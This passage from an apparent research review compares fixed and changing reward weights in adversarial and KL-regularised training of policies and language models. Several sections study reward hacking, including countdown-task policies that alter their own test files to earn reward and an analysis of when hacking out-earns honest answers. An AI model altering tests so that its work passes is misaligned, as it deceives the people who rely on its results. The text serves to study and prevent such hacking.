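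This is close to the idea behind *Learning from Few Samples*, except that the scores trigger the change. On test prompts, the score for depicting the right objects was 0.63 before training and 0.93 after. If the scores during training were similar, the average penalty rose from about 63% to 93% of its full strength, and the reward's influence relative to the penalty fell by about a third. The method normalises rewards within each group before it applies the penalty, so normalisation does not undo this change.

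Zhu and colleagues compared the adaptive penalty with a constant one at full strength. The reward rose faster with the adaptive penalty, and they saw very little loss of quality in sample images. However, no score can exceed 1, so the adaptive penalty is never stronger than the constant one and is usually weaker. In separate runs, a smaller constant penalty also sped up training. The faster progress may therefore be due to a weaker average penalty rather than adaptation. A constant penalty at about 80% of full strength would have been a better control.

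The controls are better in *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis*, the motion-generation paper in which the adversarial weight rises when the discriminator becomes too strong. Its constant weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 span the whole range of the changing weight, so one of them must be within 0.01 of the changing weight's average and comes close to matching its total exposure. The changing weight beat all three, so a difference in the average is unlikely to explain the result.

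### From cloning to an adversarial reward

*Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* gradually replaces behaviour cloning with an adversarial reward. At update t, the loss is

α_t · (cloning loss) + (1 − α_t) · (adversarial loss), with α_t = α₀^t

The researchers set α₀ to about 0.933, which halves the cloning weight every ten updates. After 50 updates, the adversarial loss has about 97% of the weight. They chose this pace by measuring how long cloning alone took to converge.

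The experiments trained policies to control five simulated bodies, with three random seeds for each method, and measured the final return over 20 attempts per seed. One alternative was to finish cloning before switching to the adversarial loss all at once.

| Task | Adversarial loss only | Cloning, then an abrupt switch | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 |
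| Hopper | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 |
| Reacher | −9.8 | −9.8 | −8.0 |
| Walker2d | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 |

The gradual change gave the highest return on every task. However, its advantage over the adversarial loss alone was tiny on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the large difference on Ant came with standard deviations of about 1,000 for both methods. The clearest benefit of the gradual change was that the policies usually learned much faster.

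The abrupt switch often produced very poor policies, and on Hopper the policy was no better than random. This suggests that how the weight changes during training can matter a great deal, even when two runs end with the same loss. The comparison does not entirely isolate this effect, because the cloning stage used only 70% of the demonstrations and kept the rest for validation. The researchers suspect that the policy generalised worse because training started from a network already trained on part of the data.

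Another experiment used a single demonstration to compare changing α gradually with holding it at several constant values. Policies learned faster with a larger constant but ended with lower returns. Changing α gradually gave both fast learning and the best final returns, most clearly for Ant and Walker2d.

The total amount of cloning differs greatly between these runs. The falling weights add up to the equivalent of about 15 updates of pure cloning, however long training continues. Over 500 updates, a constant weight with the same total would be only 0.03. Larger constants apply far more cloning, and they keep applying it at the end, when the policy may be overfitting to its one demonstration. The experiment therefore shows that removing the cloning loss is better than keeping a substantial amount of it, but not whether a gradual decline is better than a very small constant weight.

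Another experiment raises doubts about how much the discriminator contributes. The researchers fixed α at 0.5 and never trained the discriminator, so its rewards were meaningless. The policies still learned faster than with ordinary adversarial training and reached higher returns than with cloning alone. The researchers think this is probably because the meaningless rewards made the policy act more randomly in unfamiliar situations, where a cloned policy tends to give high probability to wrong actions. As with the shuffled text in Wang's household tasks, a second training signal can help even when it contains no information.

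In a driving game where the policy's only input was images, most of the final performance seems to have come from cloning. Cloning alone scored 695, the adversarial loss alone scored 420, and the gradual change scored 733. The expert scored 740. The standard deviation was 98 for cloning alone and 46 for the gradual change.

### A growing weight on imitation

*Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* trains agents that must cooperate without seeing each other's decisions or communicating. Each agent stores the most successful parts of its own past behaviour. Its discriminator learns to distinguish these from its ordinary behaviour, and the agent earns

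r + λ · [ log D − log(1 − D) ]

Here r is the reward from the game, and λ is the weight that grows exponentially as the stored examples improve.

The paper measured that improvement in a simulated battle from the video game StarCraft. The returns of the stored examples rose during training, and the agents killed more enemies. The method also did well overall. In one game, two rescuers can catch a dangerous animal together for 11 points or a safe one for 5. They lose 30 if only one of them goes for the dangerous animal and the other catches nothing. Over five random seeds, agents trained with this method learned to catch the dangerous animal, while agents trained with two standard algorithms settled for the safe one.

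In two StarCraft battles, the agents won 96% and 87% of evaluation games. The same algorithm without self-imitation won 45% and 23%. A version that stored only whole episodes, without the successful fragments, won 85% and 76%. These comparisons are good evidence for imitation and for storing fragments, but none tests a constant λ, so how much the growing weight contributed is unknown.

This schedule therefore lacks the same evidence as the decay in *Learning from Few Samples*. Both papers show that something improves during training, but neither shows that the weight should change in response. They also draw opposite conclusions about how to change it, although both improvements seem to be reasons to trust the learned reward more. A better discriminator should direct the policy more reliably toward its target, and better stored examples give the policy a better target to imitate.

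### A KL penalty that weakens

Lowering the KL penalty has a similar effect to raising the reward weight. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested a schedule for this penalty on a language model that summarises Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model, which they treated as the true measure of quality, to label the training data for a smaller one. They then trained the policy with the smaller model and scored the results with the larger one.

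They designed the schedule to test an explanation for the success of reference resets. A reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, so the penalty stops pulling the policy back toward its original starting point. Suppose training converges before every reset. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then applies once per round, and after i rounds the policy is proportional to

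π0(y) · exp( i · r(y) / β )

Keeping the original reference model and dividing β by the round number i leads to the same optimum as resetting the reference model each round. If resets help only because they weaken the restraint, a penalty of β/i should work just as well. This is like giving the reward a weight of λ in the first round, 2λ in the second and 3λ in the third.

The schedule clearly improved on a constant β but did not match the resets. Ackermann and colleagues show this in a plot for one model with a billion parameters and do not say how many times they repeated the runs. They also found no constant β that matched the resets. For the same model, the judge preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a constant penalty. Resets also helped two of the three other models, by 8 and 16 percentage points, but made almost no difference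 to the third.

This comparison is unusually strong because the schedule and the resets have the same theoretical optimum in each round, yet they produced different policies. The history of training can therefore affect the final policy even when the theoretical optimum doesn't depend on it, perhaps because real training stops before it converges or because the network settles in a local optimum. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is accurate, whereas the weakening penalty allows it to leave.

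The improvement over a constant β is also some evidence against decay, since the learned reward gained influence as training went on and the final policy was better for it. However, the reward model was frozen, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the reward model improved alongside the policy.

The reward had a constant weight in all of these runs, so runs with the same number of updates had the same total exposure to it. Only the restraint on the policy varied. The constant penalties they tried for this model, from 0.03 to 0.08, also seem to cover the relevant range. In a related experiment, they trained for 1,500 steps and usually reset the reference every 200. A schedule that started at β = 0.3, a typical value in their reset runs, would fall to 0.0375 in the eighth round. The constant penalty with the same average ratio of reward to penalty would be about 0.07.

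### The comparisons side by side

Only two of these experiments come close to matching total exposure: the motion-generation experiment, whose constant weights cover the range of the changing weight, and the test of a weakening KL penalty, which does not change the reward weight. In both, changing the weight or penalty gave better results than keeping it constant, but the learned reward did not steadily lose influence in either experiment.

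In the film-trailer experiment, the constant weight added up over training to twice the schedule's total. ICPO's control had no bonus. The constant cloning weights probably applied much more cloning than the falling one. *Learning from Few Samples* does not report its control's weight. None of these experiments compares a falling weight on a co-trained reward with a known constant weight.

The table also includes two experiments from earlier sections in which the weight on an added reward falls. These are Wang's test of a prediction reward and *From Connectivity to Rewards*, which raises the weight before lowering it.

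| Experiment | Direction of the weight | Kind of reward | Control | Effect on the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Few Samples* | Falls | Score from a co-trained classifier | No adaptive weight; replacement not stated | Higher score with the schedule, by an unstated amount |
| Huang and colleagues (ICPO) | Falls to zero | Rule-based bonus | No bonus | Mathematics: between 1.5 points worse and 0.5 better. Other subjects: 1.0 to 2.6 points better |
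| Zhao and colleagues | Falls to zero | Score from a frozen judge | Constant 0.5; no judge | Task score of 0.447, against 0.334 and 0.413 |
| Wang | Falls | Rule-based prediction reward | Constant weights from 0.01 to 0.1 | Collapse with the falling weight and with the constant ones |
| *From Connectivity to Rewards* | Rises, then falls to zero | Score from a co-trained network | No learned reward | Generally better; success in one maze rose from 0.72 to 0.87 |
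| Moskovitz and colleagues | Adjusts to keep scores at their targets | Several reward models | Training that can exceed the targets | Better performance in evaluation |
| Zhu and colleagues | Falls relative to the KL penalty as scores rise | Fixed measures of image content | Constant penalty at full strength | Faster gains in reward, with little visible loss of quality |
| *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* | Rises when the discriminator is too strong and falls when its influence weakens | Co-trained discriminator | Constant 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 | Best results across the paper's metrics |
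| *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* | Rises as the cloning weight falls | Co-trained discriminator | Constant mixtures; adversarial loss only; abrupt switch | Faster learning, with similar or higher final returns |
| *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* | Rises exponentially | Co-trained discriminator | None with a constant weight | Unknown for the schedule itself |
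| Ackermann and colleagues | Rises relative to the KL penalty | Frozen reward model | Constant penalty; reference resets | Better than a constant penalty, worse than resets |

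## Keeping the weight and restraining the learned reward instead

Lowering the learned reward's weight, λ, is one way to keep a co-trained reward from disrupting the policy. Engineers can also change how often the discriminator trains, what it trains on, how its score becomes a reward, and how that reward combines with others. Several recent systems do this while keeping λ constant.

### Slowing the discriminator

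*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* introduces GAPT, which trains a policy to accompany a live melody with chords without seeing the notes to come. Pretrained reward models score how well the chords fit, and a policy trained on those scores alone tends to repeat a few safe chords. GAPT adds a discriminator that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in a collection of songs. The policy receives an additional reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, with the same constant weight as the other rewards.

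For the first 200 policy updates, GAPT updates the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, it updates the discriminator only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 40 times in the first phase and 27 times in the second.

The threshold of 1.0 is above 0.69, the highest average reward an optimal discriminator can give, so a higher average than 1.0 means that the discriminator has not kept up with the policy. When scores are high, GAPT trains the discriminator further, which should lower them. *Learning from Few Samples* deals with high scores by decaying their weight, which does not remove their cause.

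When the researchers removed the adversarial reward, a measure of the variety of the policy's chord sequences fell from 25.5 to 20.9 over three training runs. Real songs scored 27.9. Harmony, the share of the time that the melody note belonged to the chord, fell only from 0.497 to 0.477. Doubling the adversarial weight reduced harmony to 0.456 without adding variety. These runs show that the weight matters, but it was constant in each of them. The researchers also did not train a version without the rule for updating the discriminator, so they have not demonstrated their claim that the rule stabilises training.

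A changing reward can make PPO's value function inaccurate, but this does not seem to have been a serious problem for GAPT. The researchers compared the value function's predictions in runs with and without the adversarial reward. The difference closely followed the adversarial reward, so the value function apparently adapted to the changes. Infrequent discriminator updates may have helped.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in VARL, a method for training language models on a verifiable reward together with a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. It trains alone for the first 20 steps, and after that it trains only when its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs is below 80%. This threshold is meant to stop it from becoming too strong for the policy, since a near-perfect discriminator gives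 almost every output the same low score. Damani and colleagues present the threshold as a design choice and do not isolate its effect.

### Keeping the discriminator up to date

A discriminator that learns too slowly causes a different problem. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes UserLM-2.0, a language model trained to play the human side of chatbot conversations so that developers can test their assistants on it. The model must convey everything in a task description and write like a real user. A small discriminator gives a naturalness reward of 1 if it rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise.

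In early experiments with a frozen discriminator, the policy earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, which real users do not do. The researchers then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Each retrained version could detect the simulated conversations from earlier in training, so the policy had to find new ways to pass.

They compared four versions of the model. In the table, a conversation is valid if it passes as natural, meets basic quality checks, ends properly and covers at least 80% of the task.

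| Training | Passes as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning without a naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning with a frozen discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning with a retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 46.2% |

The best simulator from earlier work produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time, and real conversations met the same criteria 80.2% of the time.

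The naturalness test is lenient, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors rates it as at least 50% likely to be real. Gul and colleagues trained the strictest detector separately for each simulator. On average, it rated the model's conversations as 25.3% likely to be real before reinforcement learning and 9.4% after. Retraining the discriminator therefore did not make the policy hard to detect. Most of the increase in valid conversations came from staying on task and ending at the right time.

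Even so, the difference between the frozen and the retrained discriminator is very large. The frozen one gave worse results than using no naturalness reward, so reducing its weight to zero would probably have helped. Results with the retrained one were much better than with no naturalness reward. This pattern is the reverse of the usual rationale for decay, but it agrees with the film-trailer experiment, where the judge was frozen and lowering the weight helped.

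### Remembering old outputs

To keep the discriminator from forgetting how to detect earlier outputs, VARL takes half of the discriminator's examples of policy outputs from recent batches and half from a random sample of all the policy's outputs so far that passed the verifiable test. UserLM-2.0 also splits its training data between the latest 25 steps and earlier history. Neither paper compares this with using recent outputs alone.

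Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that proposed the decay schedule, made that comparison in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They trained two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat. The discriminator trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from GPT-5 and one from the policy. In the standard method, the policy's answer in every pair is fresh. In the new version, half of the pairs come from a pool of the 4,096 most recent pairs, which covers about 16 steps. The discriminator trains on the same number of pairs either way, and the policy still trains only on its fresh answers.

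Like the logit, the optimal score for an answer is a difference of logarithms, plus a constant. The difference is the log of the answer's probability under GPT-5 minus the log of its probability among the policy answers in the discriminator's training data. Mixing in older answers changes the second probability and therefore the reward.

Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. GPT-5 gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the current policy does the opposite. A discriminator trained only on fresh policy answers scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If half the training pairs instead use answers from recent policies that gave A and B equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward still favours A, but it reacts less to the latest change in the policy.

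In this example, the pool has the same effect as multiplying the reward by 0.72, which group normalisation would cancel. With many kinds of answer, the pool shrinks some gaps more than others, which can change the advantages. The researchers checked this by giving the same answers to the final discriminators from both methods. Within each group of answers, the two discriminators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.80, so they agreed on most comparisons but not all.

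Three language models judged the trained policies' answers against reference answers, where a score of 50 meant equal quality. Adding old pairs raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the policy and the judge. The gain was small but appeared for both policies, with all three judges and on all four sets of questions. Each comparison used three pairs of training runs.

In one run that Ma and colleagues examined more closely, the discriminator's accuracy on the newest answers also varied less. Over 748 updates, it fell below chance once, compared with six times without the old pairs. They caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the old pairs on the discriminator, because the two policies were producing different answers.

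The discriminator's accuracy averaged about 90% with either method, well above the point at which VARL stops training its own discriminator, but the policies still improved on their starting models. The logarithmic reward may explain why such a strong discriminator remained useful, since it is less prone to going flat than VARL's reward, which is D itself.

### Limiting what the discriminator sees

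A discriminator can also become too strong by finding an easy clue. Damani and colleagues tested this with a policy that writes stories from prompts posted on Reddit. In one version, the discriminator received the complete stories. In another, it received short descriptions of their plot, style and tone that a separate language model wrote.

The discriminator that read complete stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training. Training with the descriptions was steadier and produced a higher quality reward. This is one of the few experiments to show instability in a co-trained policy and then reduce it. The instability came from a superficial clue rather than an excessively high score. A smaller λ might have reduced the swings, but the discriminator would still have rewarded the wrong property.

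Other systems hide information from the discriminator for similar reasons. Gul and colleagues gave their discriminator only the user's side of each conversation, because the assistant's replies revealed every simulated conversation. GAPT's discriminator receives the chords but not the melody. When the researchers gave it both, the policy's variety fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and its harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspect that the discriminator memorised which melodies and chords went together in the training songs.

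Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the discriminator's labels instead. They train language models on worked solutions from experts. They label the policy's solution as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert, and label expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as bad. Both classes then contain the expert's and the policy's styles of writing, so the discriminator cannot do well by recognising the author. They argue that this pushes it toward judging the reasoning.

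### Limiting the size of the reward

An engineer can cap the learned reward to prevent excessively high scores. Damani and colleagues argue for a bounded reward because extreme values make policy gradient updates noisy. They compare D mathematically with the logit, −log(1 − D) and the square root of D/(1 − D), and choose D because only it has an upper limit. They used D in all their experiments, so they did not measure how much the bound contributes to stability.

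They also want a reward that is positive on average, because VARL multiplies it by 1 if the output is correct and by 0 if not. Suppose a program passes its tests and has D = 0.2. The logit would give it a reward of −1.39, while a failing program would get 0, so the policy would learn to fail. With D as the reward, the passing program gets 0.2.

The unbounded formulas have nevertheless worked in other systems. GAPT uses −log(1 − D), and its rule for updating the discriminator tends to keep the average from staying high. Group normalisation also limits the effect of extreme scores, since no advantage in a group of eight answers can exceed 2.65.

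How often the discriminator scores an answer can matter more than the range of its scores. Fanconi and colleagues used the logit as the reward and compared three versions. The first scored only the last token and applied that score to the whole answer, the second scored every 15th token, and the third scored every token. Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, it reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for every 15th token and 38.4% for every token. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 70.1%. All three versions used the same reward formula, so the logit's unlimited range cannot by itself explain why scoring every token failed.

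A bound also does nothing to stop a policy from exploiting the discriminator's mistakes, as the simulated users did with the frozen discriminator.

### Multiplying rewards instead of adding them

VARL's reward for an output is

R = c · D

where c is 1 if the output passes the verifiable test and 0 if it fails. An output that fails earns nothing, however much it resembles the demonstrations. The formula needs no λ to balance the two rewards, and putting one in front would scale both of them together.

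Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model fixed bugs in Python programs. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the test reward alone. The policy trained only on tests often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. With VARL, the policy made small changes much like those of human programmers.

In the story-writing task, the verifiable reward was a language model's judgement of whether the policy's story was better than a human one. A stronger model judged the final policies. VARL raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifiable reward alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories. More than half of the stories from that policy had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories.

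The third task, countdown, tests reward hacking directly. The policy has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution, so it can earn the reward by altering the test. A separate, unaltered test measures its true accuracy.

Training on the flawed test alone produced a policy that altered the test almost every time. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the hacking rate was about 1%. The demonstrations came from another language model, and 10% of them contained the same kind of hacking, so the discriminator did not need perfect examples.

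Damani and colleagues also tried restraining the policy with a KL penalty instead of a discriminator, with β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hacking rate stayed above 96% at all three values. They explain that a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, which keeps the penalty low.

These penalties also appear to have been far too weak. Suppose the starting model alters the test in 1% of its answers to a problem that it cannot solve. A policy that always alters the test, but otherwise writes like the starting model, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.046, while hacking raises the reward from 0 to 1. β would have to exceed about 0.22 for the best policy under a KL penalty to hack less than half the time on that problem. The discriminator worked better than weak KL penalties in the experiment, but a much stronger penalty might also have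 helped.

The researchers then replaced the product c · D with the sum c + D. In bug fixing, this made little difference, probably because a small edit also tends to look human and the two rewards rarely conflict. In the countdown task, the sum did much worse, because a hacked answer still earned the full reward for passing the test even when the discriminator had detected it.

To see why, suppose the discriminator scores honest answers 0.6 and hacked ones 0.05. The table gives the average reward for an honest policy, at VARL's accuracy before and after training, and for a policy that always hacks.

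| Reward | Honest, 20% correct | Honest, 60% correct | Always hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Test + 0.5 × D | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Test + D | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Test × D | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

With the sum at full weight, honesty earns more reward than hacking only once the policy is good at the task. Hacking earns more at the start, so the policy may never get that good. With the product, honesty earns more throughout.

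On hard problems, every answer in a group may fail. The product then makes every reward zero, so the policy learns nothing from the discriminator, whereas a sum would still reward the better attempts.

VARL combines the product with stored outputs, restricted inputs and a threshold on the discriminator's accuracy. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that all of these together reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

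### An improving discriminator at constant weight

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed GDPO) add the rewards instead of multiplying them. They train a policy to solve mathematics problems and divide its reasoning into slices of roughly 320 tokens or fewer. A smaller language model, the discriminator, marks each slice as sound or unsound. The policy's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the fraction of slices marked as sound. Both parts keep a weight of 1 throughout training.

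The discriminator is trained alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's reasoning from reference solutions. It is also trained to accept slices from solutions that reach the right answer and reject slices from those that do not. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on two years of the AIME competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 38.0 |
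| Final answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a frozen discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With a co-trained discriminator | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Co-training added 2.7 points on the 2024 problems and 2.3 on the 2025 ones. Each year has only 30 problems, so each gain is less than one extra correct answer per attempt at the competition. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over 30 attempts, which reduces noise. Training the discriminator on only one of its two goals gave scores between those of the frozen and fully co-trained versions.

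Co-training the discriminator worked better than freezing it. It should have worked worse if an improving discriminator regularly made late training unstable at a constant weight. The bounded reward may partly explain this result, and so may the second training goal, which ties the discriminator to the correctness of the final answer. A falling weight might have worked better still, but we can't tell from this comparison.

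In another experiment, the researchers stopped each solution after three slices and used the discriminator's judgements as the only reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.7%, slightly above the 56.3% from training on final answers, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. If GRPO normalised the rewards in the usual way, decaying the discriminator's weight would do almost nothing in this recipe, because the weight on a single reward cancels out.

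### How late decay could bring back reward hacking

In the countdown task, the discriminator keeps hacking from increasing the reward, so lowering its weight late in training could bring the hacking back. This is an inference from experiments that either kept the weight constant or left out the discriminator.

The table of countdown rewards shows how it could happen. By the end of training, when 60% of honest answers are correct, the two rewards add up to 1.20 for honesty and 1.05 for hacking. If the weight on the discriminator falls to 0.5, the total is 0.90 for honesty and 1.03 for hacking. Hacking starts to earn more than honesty when the weight drops below about 0.73.

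VARL's reward is a product, c · D, with no separate weight to lower, so decaying the discriminator's influence would require a different formula. One option is c · (1 − λ + λ · D), which equals the original reward at λ = 1 and the test reward alone at λ = 0. With the same scores, hacking earns the higher reward once λ drops below about 0.56, even if the discriminator still detects every hacked answer.

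The course of VARL's training makes this more plausible. Hacking increased briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost nothing, even though the policy had already found the hack and the flawed test would still have rewarded it. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise hacked answers once they became common.

The policy would also have to produce some hacked answers for training to reinforce them. VARL generates 1,024 answers per step, so a hacking rate of 1% would mean about ten hacked answers per step. If the rate had fallen to one in a million, the hack would probably not appear again in a run of this size, about 117 steps. Late decay is therefore safer when the policy has almost stopped hacking.

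Decaying the discriminator's weight could do similar harm in music and simulated conversation, where training without the discriminator made the chords less varied and the simulated users less natural. Those runs never used the discriminator, so withdrawing it late could do less damage.

However, a discriminator does not prevent every kind of reward hacking. When the researchers removed GAPT's rule-based penalties but kept the discriminator at full weight, the policy learned to produce malformed chord sequences.

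The risk also depends on how good the remaining reward is. In bug fixing, decay would probably lead the model to rewrite whole programs again, which pass their tests but are harder for a programmer to review.

VARL's countdown task would be a good place to test the inference. Researchers could save the policy and discriminator after the early burst of hacking had ended, then continue training two copies, one with a constant weight and one with a decaying weight. If the hacking rate rose only in the second copy, the decay would be the cause.
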